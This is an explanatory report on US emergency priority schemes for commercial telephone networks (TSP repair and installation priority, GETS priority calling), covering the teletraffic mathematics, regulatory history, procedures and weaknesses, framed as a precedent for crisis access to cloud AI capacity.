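# Emergency Priority Schemes on Commercial Telephone Networks, and What They Suggest for Cloud AI

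## Why emergency callers need priority on shared telephone networks

In an emergency, American officials, hospital staff and utility crews mostly use the same commercial telephone networks as everyone else, when everyone else is calling too. Since the 1980s, the federal government has therefore arranged in advance with the companies that own those networks to give certain users priority. The official label for the people and services that qualify is national security and emergency preparedness (NSEP). Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) puts registered circuits first for installation and repair, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives authorized callers priority on landline networks, and Wireless Priority Service (WPS) does the same on mobile networks. These schemes are a useful precedent for cloud AI, where people defending a country's infrastructure in a crisis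 would also compete with ordinary customers for privately owned capacity.

### Networks sized for an ordinary busy hour

The wire from a house to the local telephone exchange serves only that house. Beyond the exchange, callers share trunks, the connections between switches. Each trunk carries one call at a time. Leijon explains in *Introduction to Basic Teletraffic Theory*, a course text from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications), that a permanent path between every pair of telephones would be "astronomically expensive", so companies keep the equipment in a common pool. Each call takes what it needs from the pool and returns it afterward.

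Engineers size the pool of trunks for the busy hour, the hour of the day with the most traffic when averaged over many days. Iversen (2015) writes in *Teletraffic Engineering and Network Planning* that, as a rule of thumb, 5 to 8% of subscribers should be able to talk at once in that hour, and fewer than 1% on international calls. The ITU recommends that companies measure the busy hour every day of the year. At the average load of the 30 heaviest of those hours, at most 1% of calls should fail for lack of a trunk, and at the average of the five heaviest, at most 7%. Even this leaves a lot of equipment idle, because a whole day's traffic is only about eight times that of the busy hour. A company that built enough trunks for the worst hour of a decade would earn nothing from the extra ones for the rest of it.

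A disaster can overwhelm an undamaged telephone network if people try to make more calls than it can carry. Giving emergency callers priority helps with this congestion, but it doesn't help a caller whose own line is dead. Physical damage calls for priority in repair instead. Congestion and damage often occur together, and a cut cable or a flooded exchange can itself cause congestion by reducing the network's capacity.

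### How fast a trunk group fills

Telephone engineers measure traffic in erlangs, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang. The traffic offered to a group of trunks is the rate of calls multiplied by their average length. Five calls a minute, each lasting three minutes, make 15 erlangs, so an average of 15 trunks would be busy if there were always enough for every call.

Erlang's 1917 formula gives the share of calls that find every trunk busy. Its derivation, in Leijon's version, balances flows. Suppose the group spends a proportion $P_j$ of its time with exactly $j$ trunks busy. New calls push it from $j$ to $j+1$ at the arrival rate times $P_j$. Calls that end pull it back at $(j+1)/h$ times $P_{j+1}$, where $h$ is the average call length, since $j+1$ calls in progress end $j+1$ times as often as one. In a steady state the two flows are equal for every $j$, and solving the chain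 of equations gives, for $N$ trunks and $A$ erlangs,

$$B = \frac{A^N/N!}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} A^k/k!}.$$

This example uses a group of 100 trunks and three-minute calls. At a load of 80 erlangs, the group stays comfortably within the 1% blocking target. The heavier loads below are two and eight times as large.

| Offered load (erlangs) | Calls attempted per hour | Share blocked | Calls carried per hour |
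|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,600 | 0.4% | 1,594 |
| 160 | 3,200 | 38% | 1,969 |
| 640 | 12,800 | 84% | 1,996 |

When demand rises eightfold, the network completes only a quarter more calls, because its 100 trunks can carry at most 2,000 three-minute calls an hour and were already close to that limit. If half the trunks fail on an ordinary day, the remaining 50 receive 80 erlangs of traffic, and by the same formula about 39% of calls fail.

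The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at random (a Poisson process) and that a caller who finds no trunk gives up. The first assumption is reasonable for a large population on a normal day. The second is false in an emergency, when people redial and each redial adds to the load. The 640 erlangs are therefore best read as already including redials, which makes the 84% a rough figure for each attempt rather than for each person. The formula also describes a steady state, so it fits a surge that lasts an hour better than the first minute of one.

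An emergency manager with no priority has the same chance of getting through as everyone else, about one in six per attempt. If each attempt were independent of the last, he would need between six and seven on average. Ordinary network design tends to keep the odds equal. Iversen writes that in overload, engineers try to prevent some groups of subscribers from being shut out while others get through easily, an aim he calls "the collective misery".

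### Why a short wait is enough

A telephone network can help the emergency manager without keeping trunks empty for him or cutting anyone off, because calls end all the time. With 100 busy trunks and an average call of 180 seconds, a trunk comes free every 1.8 seconds on average. If the switch gives the next free trunk to a waiting priority caller, he gets through almost at once.

He may find other priority callers ahead of him, and their number depends on how much traffic the priority group generates. Call that load $A_p$ erlangs. The average wait $W$ has two parts. The first is the time until the next trunk comes free, $h/N$. The second is the time to clear the priority callers already in line. Their average number is their arrival rate times $W$, and each needs one more trunk to come free, so this part comes to $W A_p/N$. Adding the two and solving for $W$,

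$$W = \frac{h}{N - A_p}.$$

At a priority load of 5 erlangs, or 100 three-minute calls an hour, the average wait is 180/95, or about 1.9 seconds. The wait rises to 3.6 seconds at 50 erlangs and 36 seconds at 95. At 100 erlangs, the priority callers alone would need all 100 trunks, so the queue would grow without limit.

This is a special case of a result that Iversen takes from a 1954 paper by Cobham. The general version multiplies $W$ by the probability that all trunks are busy, and setting that probability to one gives the worst case. Ordinary traffic affects the priority caller only through this probability, so once every trunk is full, the caller waits no longer at 640 erlangs of public demand than at 160.

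This result assumes that priority calls arrive at random, that priority callers never hang up while waiting, and that the network never cuts off a call in progress. It also assumes that priority and ordinary calls have the same average length, and that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, under which the time a call has left does not depend on how long it has already lasted. The exponential assumption matters little at light priority load, because 100 unrelated calls end at nearly random moments whatever their individual lengths. The average length matters more, because the wait grows in proportion to it. Iversen's own measurements on trunk lines, from the early 1970s, show calls averaging just under three minutes in business hours and more than four in the evening. At an average of four minutes, the wait rises from 1.9 seconds to 2.5. These figures are for one trunk group, and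 a long-distance call may have to cross several.

Priority service takes little capacity from the public when the priority group is small. Five erlangs of priority traffic occupy five trunks on average, so ordinary callers complete about 1,900 calls an hour instead of 1,996. At 95 erlangs of priority traffic, ordinary callers would share five trunks.

Iversen makes the same point with a single computer that handles two kinds of task, a light load of 0.1 erlang and a heavy one of 0.8. With no priority, both wait 12.85 seconds on average. If the light tasks go first, their wait falls to 1.43 seconds, while the heavy tasks' wait rises only to 14.28. If the heavy tasks go first, they wait 6.43 seconds and the light ones wait 64.25. Priority only moves waiting time from one class to another, so it adds little delay for everyone else only when the favoured class is a small part of the load. The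 choice of who qualifies for a priority scheme therefore affects how well it works.

### The tools of priority

Queuing, the method used in the calculation above, lets a priority request wait for the next free resource when the network would refuse an ordinary request. The network doesn't have to keep capacity idle or interrupt calls in progress.

A call can also fail before it reaches a full trunk group. In heavy congestion, operators turn away ordinary calls so that calls with little chance of connecting do not tie up the switches. The ITU lists methods for doing this, including limits on the percentage or rate of calls that a switch lets through and controls on calls to a particular destination. A priority call that is exempt from blocking passes these controls but still needs a free trunk, so exemption works best together with queuing.

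Reservation keeps some capacity for one class of user. In the form Iversen describes, the switch admits ordinary calls only while more than a set number of trunks are idle. Mobile networks can similarly hold back the last idle channel so that a caller moving between cells does not lose the call. Reservation avoids even the 1.9-second delay, but it leaves trunks empty when the public most wants them, and a trunk reserved on one link does not help if the next link is full.

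Preemption ends a lower-priority use already in progress to make room for a higher-priority one. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) analyzes preemption on a trunk group. Lower-priority load doesn't affect callers in the top class, who are blocked only when their own class has filled every trunk. With 5 erlangs of top-priority traffic on 100 trunks, that practically never happens. But a carrier can't know whether the call it cuts off is idle chat or a nurse reaching a doctor at home, and preemption connects the priority caller only about two seconds sooner than queuing would. For a small group of voice callers, that gain doesn't seem worth the harm. The case for preemption is stronger when lower-priority uses run for hours, because the wait for a free resource may be long.

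Degradation reduces the quality of a lower-priority use without ending it. Traditional telephone trunks leave little room for this, because each call occupies a whole trunk. On data networks, many users share the same capacity, so an operator can slow some of them to speed up others.

When a network is damaged, carriers have a limited number of technicians to work on it. A priority scheme can settle in advance whose circuits they repair first (restoration) and whose new circuits they install first (provisioning).

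### From the missile crisis to Homeland Security

On 21 August 1963, President Kennedy ordered the creation of the National Communications System (NCS), which first ran the American priority schemes, after communications had fallen short during the Cuban Missile Crisis the previous October. The order called for communications that would serve the federal government in all conditions, including nuclear attack, according to the NCS's report for fiscal year 2001, *Exploring Solutions for Communications Reliability*. By the late 1970s, government policy treated the country's telephone network as part of nuclear deterrence, on the reasoning that a country that could still communicate after an attack could still recover from it.

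For most of that time AT&T ran most of the network, so planners could deal with a single company. That ended when the breakup of AT&T took effect in 1984. In anticipation, President Reagan set up the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) in 1982 by Executive Order 12382. Its members were chief executives of large telecommunications and information technology companies, and it gave the president a single source of industry advice. Executive Order 12472, issued on 3 April 1984, rebuilt the NCS as an interagency body under the secretary of defense and created a national coordinating centre for telecommunications. It also called for priority services for national leaders, the military, public health officials, utilities and first responders, according to the background section of *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services* (2022) by the Federal Communications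 Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers.

The NCS moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Executive Order 13618 dissolved the NCS in 2012 but kept the priority schemes largely as they were, and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs all three.

### The rule against unreasonable preference

American telephone companies had a legal reason to hesitate before giving emergency callers priority. They are common carriers, and Section 202 of the Communications Act prohibits common carriers from unreasonably discriminating among customers or giving any customer an unreasonable preference. A carrier clearly gives a preference when it connects a governor's call ahead of others or sends its repair crew to a military base before a department store.

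Most people would say that giving emergency callers preference is not unreasonable. But a carrier that did so on its own judgement would find out whether the preference was unreasonable only after somebody complained, and it would have to defend each choice it had made in the middle of a disaster. When the FCC adopted the TSP rules in 1988, it said their essential purpose was to set standards under which carriers could answer priority requests without breaking section 202. The same worry was one of the main reasons for the wireless rules of 2000, in which the FCC declared that priority service under those rules would be "prima facie lawful", meaning lawful unless a challenger shows otherwise.

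Carriers covered by the TSP rules must give priority, while mobile carriers may choose whether to offer WPS and must follow its rules only if they do. GETS has no FCC rule of its own and relies on contracts between the government and the carriers.

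## TSP: repair and installation priority for critical circuits

TSP is the oldest of the three schemes. The FCC adopted its rules in October 1988, and the government told carriers to put them into effect in 1990. TSP gives priority to circuits, while GETS and WPS give it to calls. A circuit is a connection that a customer rents from a carrier, such as a line between a hospital and the county's ambulance dispatchers. Each circuit has its own number in the carrier's records, so the carrier can tell whose it is and repair it ahead of others.

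### The system that TSP replaced

An older scheme called Restoration Priority had covered repairs since 1967, but it applied only to private lines between cities and did not help users who urgently needed a new line. By the time the NCS asked for a replacement, its records of priority circuits no longer matched those of the FCC or the carriers, and it called the discrepancies "insurmountable", according to the FCC's *National Security Emergency Preparedness Telecommunications Service Priority System* (1988), the order that created TSP. The old scheme also had no guidelines on how many circuits could hold each of its four levels, and too many had ended up in the top ones. A repair list is little help in deciding where to send a crew if most of its circuits have top priority.

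Under TSP, users can get priority for installation as well as repair, including for lines within a city. They must justify each priority again at least every three years, and carriers must compare their records with the government's. The NCS also proposed percentage guidelines for each restoration level, so that few circuits would get the highest level.

The FCC left the shared trunks and switches of the public telephone network out of restoration priority. AT&T and other carriers had told it that they cannot identify in advance which trunks a call will use once it enters the shared network. Bell Atlantic added that after a serious failure, a carrier has to restore most of the network before it can serve anyone. The FCC agreed. TSP can therefore speed up the repair of the hospital's line to the dispatchers, but the hospital's ordinary outside calls depend on the general repair of the network.

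### One circuit, from request to repair

A private hospital that wants repair priority for its line to the ambulance dispatchers must first show that the line supports one of the functions on the FCC's list. Hospitals are on the list, in a category whose circuits normally get level 3, 4 or 5. The level also depends on how well the hospital supports its own end of the line, for instance by keeping spare equipment. CISA's manual for carriers, the *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Service Vendor Guide* (2025), calls this the service profile. The more support the hospital provides, the higher the priority level it can request.

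Because the hospital isn't a federal body, it also needs a federal sponsor, which can be any federal agency it has a connection with. The sponsor checks that the line qualifies and forwards the request with a recommendation. If the hospital can't find a sponsor, it can apply directly, with evidence of whom it asked and why they refused.

The request goes to CISA's TSP Program Office, which has up to 30 days to assign a code, according to CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Frequently Asked Questions*, although the carrier manual gives a target of ten working days for restoration requests. If the office approves the request, it issues a 12-character authorization code for that one circuit. In the manual's example, TSP0A2M6C-03, the first nine characters identify the assignment and are followed by a hyphen. The eleventh character gives the provisioning level and the twelfth the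 restoration level, with 0 meaning none. This circuit therefore has no priority for installation and level 3 for repair. A code ending in 00 cancels the priority.

The office sends the code to the hospital, which has to pass it on to the carrier in a service order. Frontier's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP)* (2018), a telephone company's ordering instructions, shows a separate field for the code on the order form. Within 45 days of completing the order, the carrier reports the code and its own circuit number to the office, which can then check that their records agree. The carrier also has to give the priority level to any other company that supplies part of the line, such as the owner of a cable it rents, because that company may have to make the repair.

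When the line fails, the hospital reports the fault to the carrier, which must have a contact available 24 hours a day. For a circuit at level 1, 2 or 3, the carrier has to send a crew outside business hours if necessary. For level 4 or 5, it has to do so only when the next business day is more than 24 hours away. If the hospital's line fails at nine on a Tuesday evening, the carrier should send a crew that night, but it could leave a level 4 line until Wednesday morning. At nine on a Friday evening, it should send a crew for either line, since the next business day is Monday.

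### Who gets which level

The FCC assigns ordinary priority circuits, which it calls Essential, to four categories. The same categories apply to restoration and provisioning. These are the normal levels in peacetime:

| Category | Examples of what qualifies | Length of outage that would do serious harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security leadership | Presidential communications, top military command, warning of catastrophic attack, talks to stop a war | A few minutes | 1 |
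| National security posture and attack warning | Intelligence, diplomacy, command of forces, continuity of federal government | A few minutes to a day | 2 to 5 |
| Public health, safety, and law and order | Police, hospitals, public utilities, air traffic control | A few minutes to a day | 3 to 5 |
| Public welfare and the economy | Food distribution, financial systems, energy supplies | A few minutes to a day | 4 or 5 |

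The categories overlap, so a hospital's line at level 3 ranks above an intelligence agency's line at level 4. A bank's payment line would not normally get a higher priority than level 4, however much money passes through it. Users who justify them in advance can also get separate levels for wartime and for recovery after an attack. Without these, a user's peacetime levels continue to apply.

Level E, for Emergency, applies only to new circuits and ranks above levels 1 to 5. It covers government responses to a disaster declared by the president, efforts to protect endangered Americans or their property, and responses to attacks or natural disasters that have damaged critical facilities. The head of a federal agency or a senior military commander can also certify that a circuit is too important to wait, and some requests for foreign intelligence surveillance qualify too. Level E lapses after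 30 days unless the office extends it. For repairs, an Emergency circuit gets a level from the table if it qualifies for one. Otherwise, it can get level 5 for 30 days.

### Before an outage, or during one

Organizations have to request restoration priority before a circuit fails, according to CISA's *Requesting TSP*. The rule seems to exist because carriers use their existing records to decide which faults to repair first after a storm, and a request made that day might take weeks to reach those records. If users could apply after a failure, everyone with a broken line would have a reason to apply, and the TSP office would have to judge their claims when it had the least time.

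Users can request provisioning priority for new circuits during an emergency, since nobody knows in advance which school, for example, will become a shelter. The program office processes these requests immediately. A carrier can take the code by telephone and receive the written order up to two working days later. If a user says it can't reach either the program office or the FCC, the carrier can accept the request without a code. The carrier may check whether a level E request is genuine, but it can't delay the work while it does so. According to CISA, the organization must still enrol before it makes the request.

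Other rules discourage users from asking for faster installation when they don't need it. The user first has to establish that the carrier can't meet the date through its normal process. Then an invocation official, who has authority to spend the organization's money on the circuit, has to approve the request. Once the user gives the carrier the priority level, the user owes any authorized cost of the faster work. Within 90 days of installation, the user also has to tell the program office what event prompted the request, whether the circuit met the need and what extra charges it paid.

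### How hard a carrier has to try

Each level guarantees a circuit's place in the order of work and, for repairs, sets the rules on sending crews at night and on weekends, but no level guarantees a repair time. The FCC requires carriers to install and restore priority circuits "promptly", which it defines as without delay. It adopted this word in 2022 to replace three different standards, but CISA's 2025 manual still uses the older phrases, such as "as quickly as practicable". Priority may make little difference on an ordinary day. Frontier gives its normal repair interval as two hours for T-1 and T-3 lines (both high-capacity circuits) and four hours for everything else. Priority matters more when there are too few crews for all the faults.

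CISA tells carriers to resolve conflicts between repairs and installations in this order:

1. Restore circuits with restoration level 1.
2. Install circuits with provisioning level E.
3. Restore circuits with restoration levels 2 to 5.
4. Install circuits with provisioning levels 1 to 5.

The hospital's level 3 repair therefore waits behind a new level E circuit for a disaster relief office. Carriers repair the circuits that control their own networks before anything on this list, because they need those circuits to repair the rest.

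Carriers still have some discretion. Between two repairs at the same level, they start with whichever they can finish first, and they shouldn't normally interrupt one to begin the other. Repairing a single cable can restore hundreds of circuits at once. When it does, the FCC allows circuits with low or no priority to come back with higher-priority circuits, and sometimes before them, so some unregistered users benefit from sharing a cable with a registered one.

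### Taking circuits from other users

The quickest way to reconnect a priority user may be to move them to another circuit. If no spare is available, the carrier can preempt another customer's circuit. Waiting for one to come free, as a priority caller does, would rarely help, because a customer may keep a rented circuit for years.

The FCC sets the order in which a carrier finds circuits for priority users. The carrier first uses spare circuits, then those of users without priority. If neither is available, it can take circuits from users with a lower priority level, starting with the lowest. It has to try to tell the people it cuts off why and for how long, but it doesn't need their consent. The FCC's sequence applies to all restoration levels and to provisioning level E. For provisioning levels 1 to 5, the carrier decides the sequence.

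Before a carrier takes capacity from the public telephone network, it has to make sure that enough remains for public use. Restoration Priority had the same condition, and the FCC kept it in 1988 because it had caused no obvious problems. The carrier decides how much is enough. The NCS expected conflicts with public service to be rare because priority circuits were a small percentage of the total.

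### An obligation that also protects the carrier

The TSP rules bind common carriers and companies whose services connect to theirs, and they protect carriers from discrimination claims under section 202. When the NCS proposed the scheme to the FCC, it also wanted the rules to override any conflicting contract. Without that override, a carrier that preempted a bank's circuit might break its agreement with the bank.

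The protection against discrimination claims works because carriers don't choose who gets priority. CISA assigns the levels, the FCC can revise them, and users can appeal to the Department of Homeland Security and then to the FCC. A carrier that restores a hospital's line before a department store's can cite the priority code the government assigned.

State priority systems could also cause conflict. One company warned in 1988 that carriers might face as many as 51 systems. The FCC decided that the federal priority level would prevail if a state gave the same line a lower priority and refused to recognize the federal level. The association of state utility regulators and the long-distance carrier MCI objected that the national defense purpose in the Communications Act did not by itself give the FCC power over service within a state. The FCC replied that it already had jurisdiction over local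 lines that carry interstate traffic, and that it was not overriding any state system yet.

Under the FCC's 2022 rules, carriers must offer TSP only for traditional, circuit-switched voice service. Priority for data, video and internet-based calls is voluntary, although CISA's web page *Priority Telecommunications Services* describes TSP as mandating priority for both voice and data circuits. A hospital that depends on a data line should therefore ask its carrier whether it offers TSP on that line.

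### Costs and scale

The federal government charges nothing for TSP. According to CISA, carriers generally charge a one-time setup fee and, for restoration priority, a monthly fee per circuit. Users may also pay for the installation or repair itself. The amounts vary by carrier.

In its 1988 order, the FCC argued that these costs would limit demand because users would weigh the price of priority against the benefit, and so wouldn't register circuits that didn't need it. But CISA now describes the enrolment and monthly costs as minimal, so price is probably a weak limit. Eligibility rules seem likely to limit demand more. The *Telecommunications Service Priority Operations Guide* (2016), a user manual from the Office of Emergency Communications, which then ran TSP, allows priority only for the minimum number of circuits that a function needs, and normally not for backup lines.

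In 2022, the FCC reported that the scheme covered about 365,000 active circuits and more than 2,000 organizations. The figure for organizations came from a budget document published in 2015, so the two numbers may describe different years. CISA doesn't routinely publish either, and these still seem to be the latest public figures. CISA explained in a Federal Register notice, *Telecommunications Service Priority System* (2023), that the program office can't determine when or how often requests will come because users apply at their own discretion.

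### Where the protection can fail

Enrolling the hospital doesn't protect all its lines, because each circuit needs its own code. Someone has to list the lines the emergency department depends on and update the list when the hospital adds or replaces one. Codes don't transfer between carriers. If the hospital switches carriers, it has to cancel the old codes, request new ones and send them to the new carrier. Unless it plans the change in advance, its lines may have no priority for several weeks.

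Even a registered line can be missing from a repair crew's records. CISA requires carriers to check their TSP records against the program office's every year, but against their subcontractors' only every three years. The company that owns the cable could therefore have the wrong priority level on file even if the company that bills the hospital has the right one. CISA advises users who report a fault to ask whether the carrier's records show TSP. If they don't, the program office can help escalate the repair, but the hospital will already have lost time.

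A lapsed code may be less of a problem than the three-year limit suggests. The FCC's rules make a level valid for no more than three years unless the user justifies it again, but according to CISA, the expiry date only prompts the program office to contact the user, and the code stays valid until someone revokes it. Under the carrier manual, if the user doesn't reply, the office sends a reminder after 30 days, then a letter to the user and the head of the organization ten business days later. After another ten business days, it can tell the carrier to remove the priority. A hospital whose telecommunications manager has left therefore has about two months to notice. A line can also keep its priority after the need for it has gone, and it then competes for crews with circuits that still matter.

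TSP's biggest gap may be that it doesn't cover equipment and wiring on the customer's premises. If a flood cuts the cable in the street and ruins the telephone equipment in the hospital's basement, the hospital won't be able to use the line even after the carrier repairs the cable. The Office of Emergency Communications made users responsible for this equipment and advised them to arrange priority through their own contracts with suppliers. For some equipment, it said users could get priority through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the government can require companies to fill certain orders first. Keeping spare equipment can also help a circuit qualify for a higher level under the service profile.

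It is hard to tell how often these failures delay repairs. The Department of Homeland Security asked the FCC to make carriers report how long they took to install and restore priority circuits in disaster areas, to compare the times with those for other circuits. Carriers objected that reporting could take staff away from repairs and that the comparison was unlikely to be useful. In 2022, the FCC declined to impose the requirement but encouraged the department and the carriers to look for another way to collect the data.

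## GETS: priority calling on landline networks

TSP covers a hospital's own line to its ambulance dispatchers, but the hospital's other calls cross trunks that it shares with the public. GETS gives calls priority on those shared trunks. The user dials an access number, enters a personal identification number (PIN) and then the destination number, and the carriers give that one call priority. GETS works from desk phones, fax machines, mobile phones and satellite phones. Users pay nothing, according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Frequently Asked Questions*, and CISA pays the carriers 7 to 10 cents a minute for domestic calls.

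### One call, from dialling to ringing

Suppose an earthquake has overloaded a city's telephone network, and the city's emergency manager needs to reach the state health department. He dials 1-710-627-4387, the number on his GETS card. An area code normally tells a switch where to send a call, but 710 doesn't correspond to a place. The body that administers North American telephone numbers assigned it to GETS, so the local carrier's switch can recognize a priority call from the digits alone.

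The switch then follows special handling instructions, which include several ways of reaching a GETS long-distance carrier, according to the Office of Emergency Communications' *How It Works* (2017). The three carriers are AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, which has replaced Sprint. A local network normally sends an ordinary call to only one long-distance carrier. With a GETS call, it tries another if it can't reach the first, so the manager doesn't have to hang up and dial each one. Engineers call this alternate carrier routing.

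If all the trunks to the long-distance carrier are busy, an ordinary call fails. The manager's call instead waits in the local network for the next free trunk, behind any earlier GETS calls. He hears no announcement that he is in a queue, so he might take the silence for a dead line and hang up. CISA says that calls can queue for up to 30 seconds, but the Office of Emergency Communications warned that callers could wait a minute or longer, perhaps because a call may queue at more than one point.

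The long-distance carrier answers with a tone. The manager enters his 12-digit PIN, and a voice asks for the number he wants. After three wrong PINs, the carrier ends the call. The carrier checks the PIN only after the call has crossed the local trunks, so anyone who dials the access number probably gets some priority for a few seconds. Checking PINs in every local switch would prevent this, but it would be a lot of work to stop a small abuse.

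Switches set up calls by exchanging short messages over a separate signalling network. For a GETS call, these messages carry a marker called "high probability of completion". The marker stays with the call as it passes from one company's network to the next, and each switch that recognizes it applies its own priority features. These include trunk queuing and trunk reservation, according to *Keeping the Lines of Communication Open*, an article from AFCEA, a trade association for military and government communications.

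The signalling network can become congested, so the marker standard that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved in 1993 also gave the messages for emergency calls a high priority level. In 1996, ANSI revised its signalling standards so that these messages would rank above those for ordinary calls. In December 1997, an industry forum agreed that carriers would make room by moving the set-up messages for ordinary calls down to level 0, the lowest. By 2001, the National Communications System expected switches serving more than 90% of the country's lines to comply.

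The manager's call is also exempt from the controls that carriers use to turn away ordinary calls in heavy congestion. The long-distance carrier hands the call to the health department's phone company, which gives it priority on its own trunks if it has installed the GETS features. The department's telephone rings as it would for any other call. If the person he wants is already on the phone, GETS doesn't cut off her call.

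GETS never ends a call in progress anywhere along the route. It also doesn't rank its users, according to *What is GETS?*, an older NCS brochure, so a governor and a power company's repair supervisor wait in the same queue in the order they called. TSP needs priority levels because a repair crew may take hours over each job, so the order of jobs matters a great deal. When the wait is a couple of seconds, as in the earlier example of 100 busy trunks, ranking callers would gain almost nothing.

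In cases of "severe congestion and national need", carriers can reserve trunks between local networks and the GETS long-distance carriers for emergency traffic only. Reservation is the GETS feature that can harm the public most, because a reserved trunk may sit idle.

### When part of GETS breaks

GETS fails open, meaning it lets calls through when it can't tell who is authorized. If the system that checks PINs fails, the carriers complete GETS calls without the check. If a fault keeps the local network from applying its full handling instructions, the call still goes to a GETS long-distance carrier, though perhaps without every priority feature.

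The access number is printed in public documents, so anyone who knew it could get priority while the PIN check was down. But the harm would probably be small. On a group of 100 trunks with 5 erlangs of priority traffic, unauthorized callers could double that traffic and the average wait would rise only from 1.9 to 2.0 seconds. Locking out every authorized user would be much worse, particularly since the disaster that caused the congestion might also have broken the PIN check. The National Communications System reported that letting calls through without the check proved useful on 11 September 2001.

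The design helps less when a call never reaches the local carrier. Hotels and offices run their own internal switches, and some of these reject the 710 area code. In 2001, the NCS was also dealing with payphones that required coins before dialing, hotels that wrongly charged for the call, and phones whose owners' business arrangements left no route to any of the three carriers. In April 1999, the numbering administrator had written to the owners of such equipment, telling them to make sure it did not block 710 calls.

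In 2017, the Office of Emergency Communications was still asking building managers to check their systems for this problem. The card therefore also lists toll-free numbers for each long-distance carrier. Users can find a blocked telephone by calling a free test line, but they have to remember to do so before an emergency.

### Why one feature is not enough

According to CISA, GETS is designed to complete 90% of its calls when call volume is eight times greater than normal network capacity. For comparison, an ordinary call in the earlier example had about a one in six chance of getting through a single trunk group at eight times its normal load.

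McGregor, Szeto and Suraci (1998), in *Performance modeling of high probability call-completion features*, modeled how local networks could complete a high proportion of GETS calls. They began with basic formulas for the features that overcome trunk congestion and checked them against a simulation of individual events in the network. They then combined these features with the others in a single model. The features included trunk queuing, trunk reservation, two versions of alternate carrier routing and exemption from network controls. They found that local carriers needed a combination of features to give GETS calls a high chance of completion across a broad range of calling patterns and stresses, including eight times overload. Ordinary calls would have a very low chance in the same conditions.

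As a rough illustration, suppose a call has to cross three trunk groups like the earlier one, each with 100 trunks and 640 erlangs of traffic, and that its chances at each are independent. An ordinary call gets through all three about 0.4% of the time. If it can queue at one of them, its chance rises to 2.4%, and if it can queue at two, to 16%. It is likely to get through only if it can queue at all three. The independence assumption is crude, because calls that fail at the first group never reach the second. But calls into a disaster area come from all over the country, so the last group on the route may well be as crowded as the first.

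Queuing can also fail by itself if the trunk group is small. The chance that no trunk comes free within $t$ seconds is

$$e^{-Nt/h},$$

where $N$ is the number of trunks and $h$ the average call length, assuming that calls end at random and nobody else is in the queue. With 100 trunks, three-minute calls and a 30-second limit, this practically never happens. With 10 trunks, it happens 19% of the time, so a small exchange with a single route out would miss the 90% target through queuing alone. If the switch could try three carriers over three separate groups of 10 trunks, with 30 seconds for each, the failure rate would fall below 1%. The caller might have to wait up to 90 seconds, though, and many people would have hung up by then.

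The NCS also used computers to model the whole network. According to AFCEA, NCS analysts compared the network in normal and stressed conditions, and calls with and without priority, to predict how much GETS would improve call completion. The models depended on up-to-date information from the carriers about their equipment. The models could help the NCS decide which features to buy, but only a real emergency could test whether the carriers had installed them properly.

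### How the government bought priority

The idea came partly from industry. In December 1990, NSTAC, the president's industry advisory committee, concluded that the government needed a programme to help emergency users get their calls through. Its later studies led to the marker standard. The White House wanted a nationwide voice service that would survive an attack or a disaster.

The NCS put GETS into the software of the public telephone network instead of building a separate network, so the government would not have to buy, install or replace any switches. The public network already had about $300 billion of infrastructure, with 190 million lines and 26,000 switches, and it met more than 90% of the federal government's telecommunications needs. The planners also decided to start with basic priority treatment and add features later, which let them offer a service years before it was complete.

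The government signed the first GETS contracts in about 1993, dealing directly with the three largest long-distance carriers, AT&T, MCI and Sprint. This was a quick way to begin, because three agreements covered the long-distance part of every GETS call. All three carriers worked from the same basic requirements, but the features they delivered differed slightly because their networks differed.

Local networks were harder because they involved many more companies. The government hired GTE Government Systems, which later became part of DynCorp, as the integrator to bring them in and run GETS day to day. The integrator contracted with four switch manufacturers (Lucent, Nortel, Siemens and AG Communications Systems) to add priority features to their products, then with local carriers to turn the features on and operate them. Most of the technical work therefore had to be done only four times,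 and each carrier could use the result.

The approach outlasted the original equipment. *Global*, a page in the equipment maker Ribbon's manual, describes an ordinary menu option that carrier technicians can use to set how many marked calls can queue at once. The default is 1,024 and the maximum is 4,096. A notice on the same page restricts the GETS software to users authorized by the NCS manager's office.

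GETS was in use years before it was finished. *Emergency Communications* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit, reports that officials and companies completed about 300 GETS calls after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, when call volume in the area was three times the usual level. GETS reached what the NCS called full operational capability on 30 September 2001, about eight years after the first contracts and 19 days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

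Even then, "full" meant end-to-end priority on about 85% of American telephone lines. Other switches would get the features when their owners upgraded the software or signed a contract. In 2017 the Office of Emergency Communications still put the figure at about 85%. A caller on one of the remaining lines can use GETS, but the call gets no priority in the local network, where congestion may be worst.

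### Contracts instead of FCC rules

As with the other schemes, lawyers worried that GETS might give some callers an undue preference under the Communications Act. In 1993, the White House told the NCS to examine the question with an NSTAC working group, and the NCS asked the FCC for a legal opinion. After a month of public comment, the FCC replied that it didn't need to rule because GETS already operated under lawful tariffs, the published prices and terms on which carriers offer a service. NSTAC summarizes this reply as a finding that the question was irrelevant. The FCC therefore never adopted a general rule that priority calling on landlines is reasonable, though it did adopt such rules for repairs in 1988 and for mobile calls in 2000.

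GETS still relied on contracts alone in 2022, according to the FCC. Contracts let the government specify technical features in detail, pay the companies for them and revise the requirements at renewal, all without a public rulemaking. But a local carrier that doesn't sign has no duty to install anything, which probably helps explain the missing 15% of lines.

The other weakness is that carriers replace their equipment for their own reasons. In 2009, the NCS expected carriers to move half of the old telephone network to internet technology by 2015 and the rest by 2025, and NSTAC had already concluded that internet-based networks might not support the GETS features. The government had avoided the cost of owning a network, but it had to plan and pay for priority again in the new one. GAO found that the NCS had not decided how to do this, and that Congress had restricted its funding as a result.

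### Who gets a PIN

The government approves organizations, which then choose the people who can use GETS. To enrol, an organization must perform a function in one of TSP's four categories or work in disaster recovery. An organization whose role is unclear, such as a chemical supplier or a television station, needs a sponsor, which can be a federal agency in the scheme or its state or local emergency management agency.

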